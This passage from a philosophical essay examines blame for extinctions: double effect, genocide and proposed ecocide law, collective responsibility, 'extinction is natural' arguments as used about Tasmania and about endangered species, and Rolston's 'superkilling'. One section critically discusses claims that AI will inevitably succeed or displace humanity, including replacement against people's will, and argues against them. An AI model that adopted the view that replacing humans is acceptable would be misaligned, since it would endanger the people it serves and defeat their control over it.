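- Aim: the captain wants the species gone, for its own sake or as a means to something else.
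- Accepted cost: the captain is practically certain that the species will die out, and hunts anyway for the oil.
- Recklessness: the captain knows there is a substantial risk of extinction and takes it without a good enough reason.
- Negligence: the captain is unaware of the risk, but a reasonable captain would have noticed it, perhaps because catches were shrinking every year.
- Blameless ignorance: nobody in the captain's position could have been expected to know.

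Only the captain who aims at extinction is an exterminator. The Dutch sailors were probably not to blame for the harm their rats did to a bird that nested on the ground, since they could hardly have foreseen it. The sailors' hunting is closer to negligence, because people on an island can notice that a bird they eat is getting scarce.

Accepting extinction as a side effect can be profitable. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that a sole owner of a slow-breeding species may make the most money by killing it off. Suppose one company owns every whale, the whales are worth $100 million, and their number grows by 5% a year. Harvesting only the growth brings in $5 million a year. If the company kills all the whales and invests the money at 10%, it earns $10 million a year. This works only if even the last whales sell for more than they cost to catch.

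Even this company does not aim at extinction, because it would earn just as much if some whales it had never heard of survived. But a dealer with a warehouse full of whale oil profits from the extinction itself, because the price of the oil will rise once there are no more whales. If the dealer pays a captain to finish off the species for that reason, the dealer is aiming at extinction, even without hating whales.

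### Double effect

According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or a means. Philosophers usually trace the idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the *Summa Theologiae* that people may kill an attacker if they intend only to save their own lives. Later Catholic writers set four conditions. The act must be permissible in itself, the agent must not intend the harm, the harm must not be the means to the good, and the good must be important enough to justify the harm. The standard example is a pilot who bombs a weapons factory knowing that some civilians nearby will die. Many people think this can be permissible, but that killing the same number of civilians to frighten the rest into surrender would be wrong.

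For Sylvan's whalers, extinction is neither the end nor the means, since the oil comes from dead whales and not from the absence of living ones. But the whalers must still show that the oil is important enough to justify the loss of a species, which would be hard when other oils could do the same jobs. The doctrine therefore does not excuse every unintended harm. The deaths of individual whales, however, are a means to the oil, so anyone who thinks it wrong to kill a whale for oil will condemn the hunt whether or not it causes extinction.

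This raises a serious problem for the doctrine. A species dies out when all its members die, so if the captain intends the death of every whale, it is hard to see how the captain could not intend the extinction. Philippa Foot described a similar difficulty in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the people trapped behind him blow him out with dynamite. It would be absurd for them to say that they intended to blow him to pieces but only foresaw his death. Without some limit on how narrowly people can describe their intentions, almost any harm could count as a side effect.

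One reply draws on Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Bratman argued that people who intend something look for ways to bring it about and change their plans if they seem likely to fail. Suppose the captain hears that a small group of whales has survived in a distant bay. A captain who aims at extinction has a reason to go after them even at a loss. A captain who wants oil will go only if the trip pays, and may be glad to have whales to hunt next year. The two captains have different intentions even if they have killed the same whales in the same way. This reply is less convincing when the captain knows that the whale in front of the ship is the last, because killing it and ending the species are then the same event.

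### Doing and allowing

Many philosophers also think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Foot argued in the same paper that our duties not to harm others are generally stricter than our duties to help them. In a later essay, *Killing and Letting Die*, she described doing harm as starting a harmful sequence of events or keeping it going, and one form of allowing harm as failing to stop one already under way.

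The whalers clearly do harm, while a government allows harm if it could ban the hunt and doesn't. On Foot's account, the sailors who brought rats to Mauritius also did harm, because they started the sequence of events in which the rats ate the eggs. So people can do harm without intending it. They can also intend a harm that they only allow. For example, a landowner might want the native snails gone and happily watch a natural competitor starve them.

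James Rachels attacked the distinction between killing and letting die in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but his cousin slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones stands by. Jones seems just as bad as Smith. A similar example can be made for species. Two developers each want a rare frog gone so that they can build on its land. One poisons the pond. The other watches the pond dry up, although he could easily save the frogs by opening a sluice gate. The second developer seems no better than the first.

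Shelly Kagan, who rejects the distinction, identified the weakness in this kind of argument. A factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases may still make a difference in others. Both developers want the frogs dead and could easily spare them, which may be enough to make the developers equally bad. If the frogs would survive only if the developer gave up half a fortune, it is plausible that the developer must give up the money rather than poison the pond, but need not spend it to save the frogs from a drought. The distinction would then affect how much people must sacrifice to prevent an extinction. It does not help the whalers, because they are doing the harm themselves and only have to stop.

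### Intent in the law of genocide

The central test in the Genocide Convention of 1948 is the perpetrator's aim. The Convention applies to certain acts committed "with intent to destroy, in whole or in part", a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. These acts include killing members of the group and deliberately imposing "conditions of life calculated to bring about" its physical destruction. In the *Akayesu* case of 1998, the international tribunal for Rwanda gave examples of such conditions, including a starvation diet, systematic expulsion from homes and the withdrawal of essential medical care.

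People can therefore commit genocide by the same mechanism through which one snail excludes another, if they take a group's food or land in order to destroy the group. If a government takes the land to grow wheat and merely expects the inhabitants to starve, international courts would not call this genocide, because they have generally read "intent to destroy" as purpose. The government may still be guilty of other crimes. The legal scholar Alexander Greenawalt argued in 1999 that knowing a group will be destroyed should sometimes be enough for genocide, as when people knowingly take part in a campaign that will clearly destroy the group.

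Governments rarely announce that they want to destroy a group, so judges have to infer that intent from what the government did. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the International Court of Justice found for the first time that a state had committed genocide. During military operations in 2016 and 2017, Myanmar's forces killed about 10,000 Rohingya, members of a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. Myanmar said it was fighting insurgents. *The Court Finally Said the Word* (Amos, 2026) explains that judges may infer genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct only if no other inference is reasonable. According to *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026), the evidence that satisfied the court included hate speech, attacks on children, and the destruction of Rohingya villages while other communities in the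 same places went untouched.

The judges voted nine to six. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* reports that the six dissenters did not doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but thought that either forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain the forces' conduct. If the army only wanted the Rohingya to leave, the destruction of the group was at most a side effect it accepted.

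Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changes. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, argue that the court's approach makes it hard to distinguish genocide from ethnic cleansing. Milanovic (2026), in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent*, finds that much of the judgment restates settled law, including the rule that evidence of genocide must be "fully conclusive".

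### Knowledge in the proposed law of ecocide

The Genocide Convention does not protect animals, and a crime that required the aim of destroying a species would apply to almost no one who has driven one to extinction. In 2021 a panel of lawyers convened by the Stop Ecocide Foundation proposed a broader test. They defined ecocide as unlawful or wanton acts committed by someone who knows that the acts are substantially likely to cause severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment. Damage counts as widespread if an entire species suffers it, and as long-term if it is irreversible, so an extinction could meet both criteria.

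The table compares the two tests, assuming for the sake of comparison that the law of genocide also covered whales.

| The captain's state of mind | Intent to destroy (Genocide Convention) | Knowledge of a substantial likelihood (2021 ecocide definition) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Yes | Yes, if the captain knows the hunt is likely to succeed |
| Accepted cost | No | Yes |
| Recklessness | No | Yes, if the known risk amounts to a substantial likelihood |
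| Negligence | No | No |
| Blameless ignorance | No | No |

Even a captain who knows the likely result is guilty only if the hunt is unlawful or wanton. The panel defined "wanton" as reckless disregard for damage that would be clearly excessive compared with the expected social and economic benefits. A captain with a valid licence would therefore be guilty only if the oil was clearly not worth the damage. This test resembles the last condition of double effect, except that the prosecution would have to show that the benefits were too small. Stop Ecocide International's *What Is Ecocide Law?* lists recklessness as a core element of the crime.

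Ecocide is not yet a crime at the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding it in September 2024. The proposal went to a working group of the court's member states, according to the Pacific news service PINA. If the members cannot reach consensus, an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of them. The Brussels Times' *Campaign for recognition of ecocide enters new phase at international court* judged it too soon to expect that majority. Mehta (2026), in *Criminalising Catastrophe*, still described ecocide as a proposal on 3 November 2026. The members' annual assembly was due to open in The Hague on 30 November, according to Jimenez Martinez (2026), in *Governing Under Siege*.

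Some countries are legislating on their own. Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News* reports that Belgium's ecocide law came into force on 1 September 2026 and that Croatia's government sent a bill to parliament two weeks later.

### When nobody's own acts are enough

Both legal tests work best when one person or organization does most of the damage. Suppose instead that 200 boats hunt a population of 10,000 whales, which would grow by 5% a year if left alone. Each boat kills four whales a year. The fleet kills 800 in the first year, while the whales add only 500. If the catch stays the same, the whales will be gone in about 20 years. If one captain gives up whaling, the whales will last about two months longer. 75 captains would have to quit at the outset to stop the decline.

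No captain aims at extinction, so none could be convicted under a test of intent. The ecocide test would also be hard to meet. Every captain may know that the fleet is wiping out the whales, but the definition concerns damage that the accused's own acts are likely to cause, and one captain killing four whales a year will not wipe out the species. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes little difference by itself. His argument gives each captain a reason to stop, but does not settle who is responsible for the extinction as a whole.

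The philosopher Markku Oksanen took up that question in *Species Extinction and Collective Responsibility* (2007). The wider debate about collective responsibility is much older. H. D. Lewis argued in 1948 that only individuals can be morally responsible, and that nobody can be guilty of what another person did. On this view, nobody is responsible for the loss of the species, because each captain is responsible only for his own four whales a year. Virginia Held replied to this kind of argument in 1970 that even an unorganized collection of people can be responsible for failing to organize when it is obvious that they should.

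The whaling nations did organize, setting up the International Whaling Commission in 1946. But for years it limited the Antarctic catch in "blue whale units", counting one blue whale as equal to two fin whales or six sei whales. Crews could therefore go on killing blue whales as the species became rare, so long as the total catch stayed within the quota. The commission could have changed the outcome, and its member governments bear more responsibility than any one captain.

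It is harder to find such a body when a species dies out because of farming, logging and pollution in many countries. Blaming humanity as a whole would be unfair to people who had little or no part in it. In *Reparations after species extinctions*, Wienhues and Donoso (2024) emphasize that people are implicated to very different degrees, and trace most of the damage to economic and social practices rather than individual choices. They think the state should be the main body to answer for these losses, because it is better placed than individuals to deal with collective problems. It could, for example, restore habitat or put up monuments to the animals that died. This is a better argument for a duty to act than for blame, because a state can be well placed to repair a loss without being guilty of it.

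The historian Patrick Wolfe made a related argument about people in *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006). Wolfe called the invasion of indigenous land "a structure not an event". It included massacres, but also laws that broke up communal land, the removal of children from their families, and forced assimilation. Settlers often seized land without official permission, and governments deplored the violence and then legalized the seizures. Anyone who looks only for a plan to destroy a people could miss how these acts fitted together. Wolfe thought settler colonialism always tends to eliminate native societies, though he did not treat every case as genocide.

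Unlike whalers, who would be glad of more whales, settlers who want the land for themselves benefit from the absence of the people living on it. Removing those people is a means to getting the land, so under the doctrine of double effect the settlers intend the removal even if they don't intend anyone's death. The judges in the Myanmar case disagreed about a similar distinction between driving people out and destroying them.

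Officials chose to recognize the stolen land as the settlers' property, and they could have refused. Explaining the outcome by structures can make it seem inevitable, and so seem to excuse the individuals involved. Many colonists avoided the question of blame by describing the disappearance of indigenous peoples as a law of nature.

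## The argument that destruction by an agent is natural selection too

Colonists who spoke of a law of nature were relying on an argument that people still use, both about other species and about humanity. In full, it has four steps:

1. Humans are products of evolution, and so, indirectly, are the machines they build.
2. Whatever a product of evolution does is natural.
3. Extinction is a normal part of evolution.
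4. Therefore, humans or machines that cause an extinction do nothing wrong.

People usually say only that extinction is natural and leave listeners to draw the conclusion. Humans did evolve, but this gives the argument little support, because people who protect rare species also evolved, as did the judges who send murderers to prison. If having evolved gave people permission to wipe out a species, it would also give others permission to stop them.

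### What "natural" means

In *On Nature* (1874), John Stuart Mill distinguished two main senses of "nature". The word can mean everything that exists or happens, including everything people do, or only what happens without anyone intending it.

A landowner who pays collectors to crush every snail on an island acts naturally in the first sense, and so does a neighbour who saves a few snails in a jar. Mill pointed out that eating food and swallowing poison both follow the laws of nature. Since every act does, calling an act natural in this sense counts neither for nor against it. In the second sense, the landowner's campaign is not natural, because somebody planned it. The argument seems to work only because listeners accept that human acts are natural in the first sense and then switch to the second, in which nobody is to blame for what is natural.

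David Hume had already made a similar point in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. In the chapter of 1740 called *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, he separated three things that people contrast with the natural. Applying them to snails gives the following results:

| "Natural" as opposed to | Exterminating the snails | Rescuing the snails |
|---|---|---|
| Miraculous | Natural | Natural |
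| Unusual | Not natural | Not natural |
| Artificial | Not natural | Not natural |

The middle row is open to dispute, because Hume thought there was no precise standard for what is unusual. But planned exterminations and planned rescues are both very rare in the history of life. None of the three meanings separates the attack from the rescue, which fits Hume's conclusion that the natural and the unnatural can never mark the boundary between virtue and vice.

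Mill had an answer to the possible reply that people should take nature in his second sense as their model. He thought nobody could seriously want this, because ploughing a field and wearing clothes both interfere with the natural course of things. Nature also kills everything that lives, often after long suffering, and he argued that if "nature does it" justified one killing, it would justify any other. He imagined a man who kills a passer-by by throwing stones and pleads that gravity doesn't stop when people are in the way either. A court would convict him of murder. Nobody blames a falling rock, because it cannot consider whether to fall.

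### From "is" to "ought"

Almost every species that has ever lived is extinct, but we cannot infer from this that the present rate of extinction is normal. If species last four million years on average, as Raup estimated, we would expect one or two of the world's roughly 11,000 bird species to go extinct in 500 years. If they last only one million years, we would expect five or six. More than 150 have gone extinct since 1500, so most of these extinctions are not part of normal turnover.

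Even if extinctions were happening at the normal rate, it would not follow that causing one is permissible. Hume remarked in the *Treatise* that moral writers move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be, without explaining the step. Anyone who infers from "extinction is normal" that "causing an extinction is not wrong" does the same. The inference needs a further premise, perhaps that it is never wrong to cause something that normally happens in nature. This premise is easy to refute. Male lions often kill the cubs of other males, and disease has killed children throughout history, but neither fact makes it permissible to kill a child.

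Scholars disagree about whether Hume thought anyone could bridge the gap between "is" and "ought". Here it is enough that people who draw a moral conclusion from facts have to supply a moral premise and defend it. Conservationists have to do this too, since the figures for birds do not by themselves show that anyone ought to save the birds.

Evolution might supply the premise if it reliably made things better. In his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, the biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most prominent defender, blamed the belief that it does on the phrase "survival of the fittest". "Fittest" means only best suited to the conditions, but it sounds like "best". Huxley pointed out that if the northern hemisphere grew cold enough, the fittest plants there might be lichens and microscopic algae.

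Huxley used the term "cosmic process" for the competition among living things for the means of life, in which the less well adapted die. He contrasted it with the "ethical process", in which people restrain themselves and help each other so that as many as possible become fit to survive. He thought society makes moral progress by combating the cosmic process instead of imitating it. He accepted that moral feelings had probably evolved, but said that immoral ones had too: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist."

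Critics found it odd that evolution should produce a morality opposed to evolution, and Huxley tried to answer them in the introduction he added to the book version of *Evolution and Ethics*. The philosopher John Dewey was not satisfied. He argued in an 1898 essay of the same title that people never set themselves against nature as a whole, but use one part of it to control another, as a gardener does with soil and water. Dewey's description is more accurate. Cooperation helps many animals survive, so Huxley was wrong to treat competition as the whole of nature. But Huxley's point about the thief and the murderer still holds, because if cruelty and kindness both evolved, people need a reason other than evolution to prefer kindness.

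### When an attack is also selection

The claim that destruction by an agent can be natural selection is partly right. Suppose an island has 900 pale snails and 100 dark ones, and that snails inherit their colour. The landowner's collectors search by eye and find 90% of the pale snails but only half of the dark ones. They leave 90 pale snails and 50 dark ones, so the share of dark snails rises from 10% to about 36%. If the collectors stop there, the next generation will be darker than the last. Their attack has therefore caused an episode of natural selection.

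The two descriptions answer different questions. A biologist asks whether inherited differences affected which snails survived, while someone deciding whether to blame the landowner asks what the landowner intended. Similarly, if a pathologist finds that a man died of blood loss, a jury can still find that his brother murdered him, because the pathologist's finding is not evidence that the brother is innocent.

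An attack need not involve selection, however. If the collectors catch dark and pale snails equally often, neither colour comes to make up a larger share of the population. An extermination can select among the snails while it is under way, but once the collectors have caught every snail, none is left to pass on its colour.

### "Doomed races" and Tasmania

The argument has done the most harm when used against people. In the nineteenth century, many Europeans believed that the peoples they called "savages" would inevitably die out when they met white civilization. In *Dark Vanishings*, the literary scholar Patrick Brantlinger (2003) traces this belief through the writing of the period and calls it "extinction discourse". He finds at its centre the stereotype of the self-exterminating savage, whose supposed love of war and cannibalism was thought enough to explain his people's disappearance.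 According to Brantlinger, an enormous literature on the subject had been growing since the late 1700s, long before Darwin published his theory.

Darwin put the belief in a scientific context in *The Descent of Man* (1871), where he predicted that within a few centuries the "civilised races" "will almost certainly exterminate and replace throughout the world the savage races". He was explaining why no living species bridges the gap between humans and apes. Such gaps appear when intermediate forms become extinct, and he expected this one to widen as Europeans eliminated other peoples and the great apes died out. The passage is racist, since it places Africans and Aboriginal Australians closest to the gorilla. The blog Evolving Thoughts points out that creationists often quote it to discredit Darwin. Darwin does not recommend the extermination he predicts, but he also does not ask whether anyone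 would be to blame for it.

The second edition, reproduced in the online archive Classics in the History of Psychology, has a longer discussion. Darwin wrote that human groups become extinct mainly through competition with each other, and that when one of two neighbouring tribes grows weaker, "the contest is soon settled by war, slaughter, cannibalism, slavery, and absorption". Here "competition" includes both one snail starving another and the deliberate killing of a defeated people, so a reader told only that a people lost the competition cannot tell whether anyone attacked them.

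Tasmania was Darwin's first detailed example. The British began to settle the island in 1803, when it had between 7,000 and 20,000 inhabitants by the estimates Darwin cites. Settlers took the land for sheep, and in the 1820s they fought a brutal war with the Aboriginal people. In 1828 the governor, George Arthur, ordered Aboriginal people out of the settled districts and then declared martial law, which allowed soldiers to shoot them on sight. The government later offered five pounds for every adult captured alive and two pounds for every child. In 1830 it sent more than 2,000 soldiers, settlers and convicts across the island in a line to drive the remaining people onto a peninsula, but they caught only two. Over the next few years, a government agent persuaded most of the survivors to leave for Flinders Island, off the north-east coast.

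Darwin gave only half a sentence to the drive of 1830, which he called "the famous hunt", and was more interested in what happened afterwards. By his figures, 120 people were left when the government moved them in 1832. There were 111 in 1834 and 46 in 1847, when officials moved them again, to Oyster Cove on the Tasmanian mainland. By 1864 only one man and three elderly women were alive. Darwin thought that the exiles had been well treated on a healthy island, and attributed their decline largely to illness and infertility caused by changed conditions of life. But he also quoted an observer who blamed mainly "their banishment from the mainland" and the depression that followed.

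Disease and a low birth rate killed off the community on Flinders Island, but officials had put the exiles there and kept them there for about fifteen years while most of them died. Calling this natural decline describes how the community died out but omits the officials' part in causing it. Historians disagree about whether the colonial government meant to destroy the Tasmanians or only to remove them, which is the question a court would ask under the Genocide Convention.

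Others attributed the decline to a law of nature. The Spectator, a London weekly, wrote in 1870 that the speed of the Tasmanians' decay "would seem to point to some such law of nature". Historian Russell McGregor's *The Doomed Race* shows that scientists who studied Aboriginal Australians at the end of the nineteenth century thought it self-evident that Aboriginal people would die out. In 1890 James Barnard, vice-president of the Royal Society of Tasmania, told a scientific congress that it had become an axiom that "inferior races" must give way, "following the law of evolution and survival of the fittest".

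Even Huxley did not apply his contrast between the two processes to the colonies. In *Prolegomena to Evolution and Ethics*, he compares a colony to a garden and imagines English settlers landing in a country like eighteenth-century Tasmania. They clear away the native plants and animals to make room for their own. Huxley treats the native people as part of the "state of nature" that the settlers must overcome, which puts them outside the society in which people owe each other help.

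The supposed law also turned out to be false. Darwin reported that the Māori population of New Zealand had fallen from about 53,700 in 1858 to 36,359 in 1872, a loss of almost a third in fourteen years. The 2023 census counted nearly 900,000 Māori. The Aboriginal people of Tasmania did not die out either. Many Aboriginal Tasmanians today descend from Aboriginal women who lived with seal hunters on the islands north of Tasmania. The belief could still do damage, because officials who think a people is doomed have little reason to protect its land or treat its sick.

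H. G. Wells, who had studied biology under Huxley, applied the argument to the English in *The War of the Worlds* (1898). His Martians, an older and more intelligent species, invade England because their own planet is dying. Before describing the invasion, the narrator reminds readers what humans did to the bison, the dodo and the Tasmanians, and asks whether Europeans can complain if the Martians fight in the same spirit. English readers who rejected natural selection as an excuse for the Martians had no good reason to accept it as an excuse for themselves. Wells talked of "inferior races", as others did at the time, and wrongly believed that no Tasmanians were left, but he called what happened to them "a war of extermination" when many of his contemporaries were calling it decay.

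The novel also separates the attack from the selection. Bacteria kill the Martians, who are less fit for life on Earth because they lack the resistance that humans inherited from ancestors who survived infection. If greater fitness gave a species the right to destroy its rivals, the invasion would have been justified at first and unjustified once the Martians became infected.

### Pyron and endangered species

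In November 2017, the biologist R. Alexander Pyron applied a version of the argument to conservation in the Washington Post article *We don’t need to save endangered species*. According to WYPR's *Scientist's Article About Upside of Extinction Triggers Firestorm of Criticism*, he called extinction "the engine of evolution", through which natural selection removes the poorly adapted. *Should we save endangered species* (Bookless, 2017) reports that Pyron accepted that human activity might soon eliminate up to 40% of species, but thought people could live well with fewer. He held that the only reason to conserve biodiversity was to give humans a stable future.

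Pyron therefore made two separate arguments. The first was that extinction is natural, which does not show that it is acceptable for people to cause it. The second was that other species matter only to the extent that humans need them. Someone could hold this second view without knowing anything about evolution, and showing that the first argument fails does not refute it.

His biology is also questionable. Many victims of the mass extinctions seem to have been unlucky rather than badly adapted. When people clear a forest, they kill species that were well suited to living in it.

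Alexandre Antonelli and Allison Perrigo, scientists at the University of Gothenburg, wrote a public letter in reply. The Dawn Bazely Lab's *Countering a Science Communications Failure* (2017) reports that nearly 2,900 scientists and supporters signed it, and objects that mass extinctions in the distant past are no reason to ignore the loss of species today. New species evolve after a mass extinction, but recovery takes millions of years. In a reply published by Island Conservation as *In Defense of Biodiversity*, the ecologist Carl Safina asked whether a new kind of daisy beside a railway could make up for the loss of the rhinoceros.

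Mill had an answer to the more general idea that past extinctions were for the best because they made room for new species. People believed that the Great Fire of London had made the city healthier. Mill wrote that if arsonists had started the fire, London would have gained just as much, and they would still have been criminals. In the same way, mammals flourished after the dinosaurs died out, but that would not excuse anyone who aimed an asteroid at the Earth.

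Pyron soon backed away from the article, admitting that he had given in to "a temptation to sensationalize parts of my argument" (Why Evolution Is True, *Biologist argues that we don't need to save endangered species*, 2017). *Is mass extinction unimportant* (Proyect, 2017) quotes him disowning the headlines, one of which was that we should worry about biodiversity only "when it helps us". Editors usually write headlines, so he may well not have chosen it, but it is close to his own sentence about conserving biodiversity only for ourselves.

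### Machines as the next step in evolution

People have been describing machines as humanity's evolutionary successors since shortly after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. In an 1863 newspaper letter called *Darwin among the Machines*, the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would eventually rule humans and urged his readers to destroy them all immediately. Butler was at least partly joking. More recent writers have made the same prediction but concluded that people should help the machines, so the prediction alone doesn't settle what people should do.

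The philosopher and historian Émile Torres collected several examples in the 2024 Truthdig essay *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. In 1989 the roboticist Hans Moravec "cheerfully" concluded that humanity had no more than a century left. He thought intelligent machines would soon be able to design and build themselves, and he welcomed them as "the children of our minds". Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found the field of reinforcement learning, says AI will inevitably succeed humanity. He thinks people should not resist this, even though the machines might "displace us from existence".

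Sutton gave four reasons in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: no single authority decides what humanity does, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they will go beyond the human level, and the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power. He suggested that people could regard the machines as their offspring and be proud of them.

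Each of these reasons supports a prediction that may be correct, but it does not follow that people should not resist. Everyone's death is inevitable, yet doctors are right to treat the sick, because it matters when and how people die. Moravec also suggested ways to "help the process along". If people can speed it up, they can presumably slow it down.

The other part of the case concerns value. In the physicist Max Tegmark's summary, Google co-founder Larry Page sees digital life as the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. "Natural" and "desirable" are separate claims, and the second deserves serious consideration. If a machine could think, feel and care about others, it would be arbitrary to dismiss its interests because it runs on silicon. Parents do not think their lives have failed because their children outlive them and turn out differently. *Homo sapiens* will eventually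 die out anyway, and machines might preserve human knowledge and art in places where no human could survive. They might also have better lives than ours, which is Shiller's reason for favouring replacement.

The value of a future with machines in our place does not depend on how the machines came about. Machines that could carry on what is valuable would be equally good news if they had appeared by magic. If they had no experiences and cared about nothing, being the next step in evolution would not make their future worth having.

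In *Human Extinction and AI*, Andrea Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) make the claim about value without appealing to nature. They think that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that people should try to prevent human extinction. They would want people to build machine successors only if a slow catastrophe, such as climate change or a series of incurable epidemics, threatened to end humanity. The successors, which should be conscious or at least rational, would save at least part of what would otherwise disappear. On this view, building successors does not imply wanting humanity to end sooner.

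Torres regards most hopes for successors as dangerous. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* (2025) distinguishes "terminal" extinction, in which our species disappears forever, from "final" extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley who say they oppose human extinction oppose only the final kind. The essay also quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who told a reporter that many AI researchers in Palo Alto believe "it would be good to wipe out people". This is Lanier's impression from conversations, so it is weak evidence of how common the belief is.

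Torres is right that speakers should make clear which extinction they mean, but sometimes goes too far. The philosopher Toby Ord has written that reaching our full potential would probably mean becoming something beyond present humanity. As Torres acknowledges, Ord does not call for *Homo sapiens* to die out. Torres still treats indifference to our survival as almost the same in practice as wanting us gone, arguing that successors would have little reason to keep us. That claim is another prediction, and people who hope to live alongside machines can consistently reject it.

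A stronger criticism in the 2024 essay concerns consent. Most philosophical pessimists who would like humanity to end want people to choose this freely, by having no children. Torres points out that a belief in inevitable succession is compatible with machines replacing people against their will, even violently. The value of the successors would not justify this, just as the hope parents may have that their children will carry on after them does not permit the children to kill them.

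Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a superintelligent AI that replaced all humans would still carry on much of what humans have been and done. They compare this to the story of Cain, who killed his brother Abel and had both good and bad descendants. In Genesis, these descendants include the first musicians and metalworkers, but Cain is still guilty of murder.

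## Other species: is extinction by human hands like murder?

Some philosophers think that causing a species' extinction can be something like murder. The best-known version is in Holmes Rolston's *Duties to Endangered Species* (1995). Rolston, a founder of environmental ethics, held that natural and human-caused extinction are "as morally distinct as death by natural causes is from murder".

### Superkilling

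Rolston thought of a species as a lineage, a form of life that parents hand down to their young over many thousands of years. One of his examples is Chapman's rhododendron, an endangered shrub of the southeastern United States. New shrubs can replace those that die, but only until the last one is gone. Rolston called driving a species to extinction "superkilling" because it destroys a kind of living thing as well as individuals, and prevents anything new from evolving from that kind.

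The tidal shore beggar's-tick is a rare relative of a common weed and has no known use. Rolston admitted that as far as humans are concerned, its extinction "might be good riddance", but he still thought people had a duty to spare it, because species are good in their own right.

Rolston held that a species goes extinct naturally when it has become unfit for its habitat, and other species then take its place, whereas extinctions caused by humans typically leave no successors. He concluded that people have a duty not to cause extinctions but no duty to prevent natural ones, except perhaps for the sake of other people who could use or study the species. He thought the duty not to cause extinctions could be outweighed, for example when a species is a pest or causes disease.

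This position combines two independent arguments. The first is that people, unlike rival species or asteroids, can understand what they are doing and stop. The second is that human-caused extinctions do more damage to the future of life than other extinctions do.

### Agency

The comparison with murder is right that people can be blamed for causing an extinction. We can blame a landowner who pays to have an island's native snails crushed, but not snails that drift there and starve the native ones. The comparison fits most other human-caused extinctions badly, because murder normally requires an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The sailors whose rats ate the dodos' eggs had no such intention. Rolston also reasonably condemned extinctions that people allow through carelessness, but those lack the intention required for murder too.

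Treating deliberate killing as the model could weaken the protection species get in practice. Under the US Endangered Species Act, federal agencies must not jeopardize listed species, whether or not they intend to. According to The Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species*, the Trump administration proposed in April 2025 to stop counting habitat destruction as "harm" under the Act and to count only intentional destruction, such as hunting. Such a rule would give little help to species that are losing their forests to farmland.

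The idea of superkilling doesn't distinguish human-caused extinctions from natural ones either. A rival snail that arrives on driftwood can end the native lineage as completely as the landowner can. If superkilling is terrible because it ends a lineage for good, it is terrible in both cases.

Comparing extinction to death also counts against Rolston's view that we have no duty to prevent natural extinctions. When someone is dying of natural causes, other people often have a duty to help. Rolston accepted that we have a strong duty not to harm other people and "a weaker, though important" duty to help them. By analogy, we would have a weaker duty to rescue species from natural threats. To deny this, Rolston needed a reason to think that natural extinctions, unlike natural deaths, are best left alone, and his argument about consequences is meant to provide one.

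### Consequences

Suppose the rival snail reaches the island in a ship's ballast instead of on driftwood. It grazes the same algae, the natives die out over the same centuries, and it takes over their role. Somebody may be to blame for bringing it, but in this case human-caused extinction leaves the same possibilities for future life on the island as natural extinction.

Natural extinctions can also end lineages and prevent the species that might have descended from them, as the catastrophe at the end of the Cretaceous did on a large scale. Rolston knew this, and described mass extinctions as rare anomalies from which life had recovered each time, but recovery took millions of years. If we judge the effects of an asteroid over that long a period, we should judge the effects of human action over the same period, during which the surviving species may well diversify to fill the gaps.

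Some gaps left by extinction fill much sooner. People wiped out the giant tortoises of Mauritius, which had spread the seeds of native trees. In 2000, conservationists began releasing giant tortoises from Aldabra, another Indian Ocean island, on an islet off the Mauritian coast, where they now eat the fruit of an endangered ebony tree and spread its seeds. Rolston's remark that "Humans generate and regenerate nothing" is also too strong. After settlers brought three European species of goatsbeard to the northwestern United States, the plants interbred and produced two new species within a few decades.

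These examples are modest compensation. Carl Safina asked Pyron whether a new daisy could make up for the loss of the rhinoceros, and his question applies almost word for word to goatsbeards, which belong to the daisy family.

Rolston's figures are a better reason for concern than his image of doors. He reported that the United States had lost at least 500 species, subspecies and varieties of animals since 1600, compared with about ten expected from natural extinction. Of 68 bird species found only in Hawaii, 41 were extinct or virtually extinct. When whole groups of related species disappear together, fewer lineages remain from which replacements could evolve. But this is a reason to fear any mass extinction, including one caused by an asteroid, and it does not show that losing a single species to a quarry is worse than losing one to a volcano.

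### Different in kind, or equally bad?

The philosopher G. Aitken looked for a difference that does not depend on numbers. In a 1998 paper, Aitken rejected both the quantity and the rate of extinctions as ways to set the human-caused ones apart, and proposed four other differences:

- Humans are a different kind of natural cause from any other.
- The extinctions they bring about are uniquely persistent.
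- Human-caused extinctions are effectively random, whereas past mass extinctions followed rules.
- The present extinctions differ in their impact, so life may not recover as it did before.

The claim about randomness is the most doubtful, because chance also played a part in past mass extinctions and people do not eliminate species at random. Hunters have done especially severe harm to large, slow-breeding animals, and rats have done some of their worst damage to birds that evolved on islands without rats. The claim about persistence is more plausible, because an asteroid strikes once, while people can keep clearing forests for centuries. But the volcanic eruptions that probably caused the largest known mass extinction, about 252 million years ago, continued for hundreds of thousands of years. If human pressure lasts, recovery may be slower, because forest species cannot return to land that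 farmers keep clearing.

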